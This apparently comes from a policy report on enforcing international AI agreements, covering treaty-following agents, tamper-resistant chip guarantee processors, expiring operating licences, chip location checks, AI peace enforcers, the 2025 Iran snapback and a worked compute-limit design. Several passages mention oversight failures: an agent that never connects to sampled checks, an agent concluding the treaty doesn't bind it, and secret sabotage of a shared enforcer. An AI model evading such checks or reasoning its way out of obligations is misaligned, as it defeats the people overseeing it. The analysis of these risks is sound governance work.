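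The largest unsolved problem is verification. A state could show its rivals a treaty-following agent while running an unconstrained one in a hidden data centre. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could connect regularly to a certified server, which would check a random sample of their legal judgements. These checks might expose a faulty agent, but they would not detect one that never connects.

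### Who interprets the treaty and who answers for a breach

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a treaty's words to be given their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Several readings may still be defensible, and government lawyers usually choose one that suits their government. If AI agents did the same, each side's agents would follow slightly different rules while claiming to obey the same text.

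The parties could avoid some of this by writing their own rules of interpretation and setting up a special tribunal, as the parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea did. The tribunal could rule on both real disputes and hypothetical cases, and agents would follow its decisions. It could also revise its interpretations, so the agents would not be tied forever to one reading of the treaty. However, states might leave the treaty if the tribunal moved too far from what they had intended. The tribunal would also work far more slowly than the agents, which would have to postpone actions of unclear legality until it ruled.

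*Treaty-Following AI* proposes holding a state responsible when its AI agent breaks the treaty anyway. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is already responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its control, even if they have no official post. The paper argues that the same reasoning can cover agents that depend on a state's computers and follow its orders. Some lawyers disagree, because the Commission's commentary describes an act of state as involving "some action or omission by a human being or group".

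The treaty could settle this argument by making each party responsible for every agent it uses. This would also close a loophole, since an agent might otherwise conclude that the treaty binds only states and so doesn't apply to it. The paper rejects making agents legal persons under international law, because this would separate them from the governments whose promises they are supposed to keep.

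### Chips that block forbidden computation

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to enforce rules without relying on an agent's judgement. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor". Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt, sign or block it. The designs would be public so that rival states could inspect them.

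To enforce a limit on training, the processor would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. Other processors would add their own work to the total and block any step that would take the model past the limit. A company could also combine the receipts for all its chips to prove that it had trained no model past the limit, without revealing what it had trained.

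If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the chip would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign receipts. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable itself permanently. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the chip must destroy itself before an attacker can get around the rules if states want a guarantee about future use. If they only want to check what has happened, the enclosure just has to make widespread tampering visible.

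The tamper response is itself an automatic penalty that can misfire. If the sensors wrongly detected tampering in one chip in 1,000 each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year, which it could tolerate. But an earthquake or a faulty batch of sensors could trigger the destruction of thousands at once, a common-cause failure that no later ruling could reverse. Petrie and colleagues do propose keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

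The processor cannot detect how people use the results. A program that searches for weaknesses in a computer system performs the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the system or attack it. The scheme would also not cover chips without guarantee processors, and Petrie and colleagues expect it to govern only the largest AI projects. They think some version is feasible, but a highly secure one could take several years to develop.

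### How the rules would change

Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a simple arrangement for a treaty, in which a small group of major states, called approvers, must all sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a limited time, for example three months, and chips then need an update. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones, so that one state cannot withhold the update that everyone's chips need.

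Requiring unanimous approval for rule changes makes it hard for one government to use the rules against its rivals, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks block any stricter rule. Suppose each approver has a 90% chance of accepting a needed change, independently of the others. Five approvers would all accept it 59% of the time, and ten would do so only 35% of the time. If extending the existing rules takes only three votes out of five, an extension would pass 99% of the time at the same odds. This strongly favours existing rules, and repeated extensions could keep an outdated one in force for years.

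A *baseline ruleset* would limit the damage if approvers abused their power or stopped cooperating. Small groups of chips could always run any program, and larger groups could run programs that the approvers had already accepted as safe. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a mistake in it might be permanent.

A state that makes its own chips could still leave the treaty gradually by producing ones without guarantee processors. Whether it would want to depends on what it could gain from a race. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race is worth *w*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. A state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *p* if there is no catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is *c*. It does better by staying when

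(1 − *c*)*pw* < 1.

If *w* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.75, the state stays as long as it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 11%, close to the 10% that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports from its own model. If the state values winning more, so that *w* is 3, the threshold rises to about 56%. Stability therefore depends heavily on how much leaders want to win, and chips can't measure that.

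The same paper argues that an agreement that only verifies compliance may be more stable than one that uses chips to enforce the rules. If one side cheats under a verification agreement, the other can resume its own work at once. If chips enforce the limit, the side that complied must first find a way to remove the restriction from its own chips, while the cheater builds a lead. Enforcement has the advantage if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive victory, which the paper describes as implausible at present.

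### Remote shutdown and exported chips

A chip's owner could block a shutdown signal by disconnecting the chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore describe an *operating licence*, a signed permission that expires. The chip stops when its licence runs out, so an authority can switch the chip off by not renewing it.

This gives the authority great power over foreign customers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, over claims that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches and argued that building them in would help hackers.

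Several states could share the power to issue licences. If a licence from any one of them is enough, no government alone can disable a rival's chips, but each can protect its own violators. If every state has to sign, violators lose that protection, but any government can shut down all the others' chips by refusing to sign. Neither rule suits every purpose, so a treaty might require every state's signature for very large training runs and only one for ordinary work.

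American lawmakers have focused on finding smuggled chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* traces the Chip Security Act to a bill of May 2025. The act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. In one method, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer.

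Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against theft and misuse. By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports to China. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

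In early December, congressional leaders agreed to put all three in the final defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress had not yet passed it. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

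Nvidia and other companies had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That same week, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

None of the reported provisions requires a remote shutdown feature, but location tracking could easily become one. If a chip must confirm its location with a trusted server before it will run, whoever operates the server can disable the chip by not replying.

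### Whether AI could prevent wars over broken promises

A much more ambitious proposal would give AI systems control of weapons to enforce peace agreements. Political scientists such as James Fearon and Robert Powell have argued that two states sometimes fight when both would prefer a settlement, because neither can trust the other to keep to it.

Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute a territory that yields 100 a year. The rising state would win a war over it 30% of the time today and 70% in a few years. War would cost each side the equivalent of 10 a year. The declining state can therefore expect 60 a year if it fights now. If the declining state waits, it will get no more than 40 a year, because the rising state will then be able to expect 60 from a war.

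The rising state would promise its rival 65 a year forever, because it would keep 35, more than the 20 it could expect from war today. But once it is stronger, it will gain by breaking the promise. The declining state knows this and attacks first. Historians call this danger the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

An AI system that controlled enough weapons could hold both states to the 65–35 split. It would have to remain stronger than the rising state even after that state has risen, and no international institution has ever been that strong. Both states could then spend less on their armies. AI systems might negotiate the details themselves, and leaders who already relied on AI to run their armed forces might trust them.

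One objection is that, as the stakes grow, a state that fears losing everything may attack before anyone has built an enforcer it can trust. To avoid this, AI would have to improve cooperation faster than it raises the stakes, and there is no good evidence about whether it will.

An AI enforcer would also be hard to verify. Examining a model's weights does not reveal everything it will do, and if two rivals trained an enforcer together, one might secretly sabotage it. States can reasonably accept this uncertainty in a small agreement that they can correct, as long as the deal is better than the alternative. The case is weaker for a permanent enforcer with more weapons than anyone else, because nobody could stop it if it malfunctioned.

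Even a perfectly reliable enforcer could make an unjust settlement permanent. The split in the example reflects each side's power when it signed, and later generations would inherit it. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders instead of their countries, those leaders could divide the world's wealth among themselves and enforce the division indefinitely. This could happen gradually, as small agreements led to broader ones that each side preferred to leave in place.

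### Expiry, renegotiation and exit

Giving commitments an end date guards against lock-in, but it also brings back the fear that the commitment was meant to remove. If the 65–35 agreement lasts ten years, the declining state gets 5 a year more during that time than it could expect from war now, and 20 a year less afterward. It will accept only if it values each year's income at least 15% less than the year before's. With a term of 30 years, a discount of about 5% is enough.

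Renewable commitments reassure less than permanent ones, because each side must consider what the other will want when the term ends. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states bind their own chips for a fixed period and renew some time before it runs out. If they sign for three years and renew every year, each will have at least two years' warning when the other decides not to renew. That helps if two years is long enough to restart a paused AI programme, but it would not help a state that is losing power relative to the other, because it would already have lost its best chance to win a war.

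Parties can renegotiate an agreement without ending it. A treaty could let them revise a computing limit every year as training methods improve, while leaving the verification rules in place. Such reviews are less useful if a state can threaten to let the whole agreement lapse unless it gets its way. The majority extension in the chip proposal removes that threat for a while.

Leaving a treaty ends a state's obligations altogether, unlike the price-based escape clauses used in trade. A year's notice, with inspections continuing throughout, would give the other parties time to respond. If exit were immediate, a state could leave on the day it gained a decisive lead.

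The treaty must also specify what happens if the parties don't agree on a renewal. Restrictions can lapse or continue until the parties agree to lift them. Whoever benefits from that default has less reason to compromise.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used such a default to get around the veto in the UN Security Council. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution.

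In resolution 2231, the Council therefore required a vote to continue the sanctions relief rather than a vote to end it. Any participant in the deal could report a serious breach, and the Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned, in what became known as the snapback. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and the other members could not veto their return.

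The United States tried to use it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Council's members replied that the United States was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the decision for six months also failed, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

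Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the European states had broken the deal themselves and had not followed its dispute procedure. On 18 October, when resolution 2231 was due to expire, all three declared that it had ended. The European Union restored its own sanctions. In November, after the board of the UN's nuclear agency demanded more information, Iran declared a September inspection agreement void.

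As its designers intended, a veto could not stop the mechanism, but the mechanism could restore only the legal duty to impose sanctions. Governments still had to carry them out, and two permanent members of the Council denied that the duty existed. A chip that enforced a rule by itself would not depend on governments to cooperate, but it would also have carried out the penalty while the parties were still arguing about whether the trigger was valid.

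The expiry date probably affected the timing. The Europeans were about to lose the snapback, so they had a reason to use it even if another few months of talks might have helped. A treaty can reduce this pressure by letting a neutral body extend the deadline while talks continue. It should also specify whether a state that has left the treaty may still trigger enforcement, and who decides whether the procedure was followed.

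### A worked example: limiting AI training

Suppose three states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ operations to train an AI model without a permit from all three. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach the limit in about 116 days. Suppose also that all large data centres in the three countries use chips with guarantee processors. The table shows one possible design. "Tested elsewhere" means that people have used a similar safeguard in another field, sometimes with poor results.

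| Part | Choice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signed receipts show that a training run has reached the limit without a permit | Untested |
| First response | The chips pause that run, save its progress and continue other work | Tested elsewhere, in freezes on blockchains |
| Confirmation | Two of three kinds of evidence must show a breach before any penalty | Tested elsewhere, in missile warning |
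| Penalty | The developer receives no permits for large runs for 90 days | Untested |
| Override | Two members of an expert panel can end the pause or cancel the penalty | Tested elsewhere, in blockchain committees; untested between rival states |
| Audit | Inspectors check records, stage false alarms and take apart randomly chosen chips | Record checks tested elsewhere, in share trading; chip inspections untested |
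| Expiry | The rules last a year, and two states can extend them for six months, at most twice | Untested on chips |

The pause comes before confirmation because a developer can resume a delayed run, but nobody can make people forget how to build a finished model. If the 100,000 chips had no other work and cost $2 an hour each, a mistaken three-day pause would waste $14.4 million. All three states would pay into a fund to compensate the developer.

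The three kinds of evidence are a second counting program written by a separate team, the building's electricity records, and an inspection of the developer's own logs. The electricity records can expose an impossible count. If each chip uses one kilowatt, 10²⁷ operations need about 278 gigawatt-hours, so a building that used only 50 gigawatt-hours cannot have reached the limit, even if many receipts indicate that it did. Refusing to admit inspectors counts as confirmation, so the developer cannot escape the penalty by hiding evidence. The pause ends if 30 days pass without confirmation.

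Each state appoints one member of the panel, and neutral countries appoint two more. The member from the accused developer's country takes no part in the case. The panel can cancel enforcement only if it finds that the alarm was false, and it cannot start or extend enforcement. It publishes its reasons so the other states can see whether members are protecting their friends.

Inspectors examine 300 randomly chosen chips at each large data centre every year. If someone has altered 1% of the chips, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. They will probably miss a smaller scheme, and will find nothing if the altered chips are in a building they do not know about.

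New rules need the signatures of all three states. If the states have not agreed when the second extension ends, the chips stop enforcing the limit but continue to report large training runs. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice, and its chips keep enforcing the limit during that year. These terms prevent permanent lock-in, but a state that expects to be ahead in two years may refuse to renew.

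The 90-day penalty is the least certain choice. It might deter a company that loses customers by falling behind, but it would hardly deter a government that expected to win a war with the finished model. To stop such a government, the treaty would depend on the chips blocking the run and on the other states finding any data centre without guarantee processors.

The states could start with a small share of their chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that parties take turns binding part of their stock, so neither has to commit everything first. The first year could be a trial in which the chips report breaches but stop nothing.
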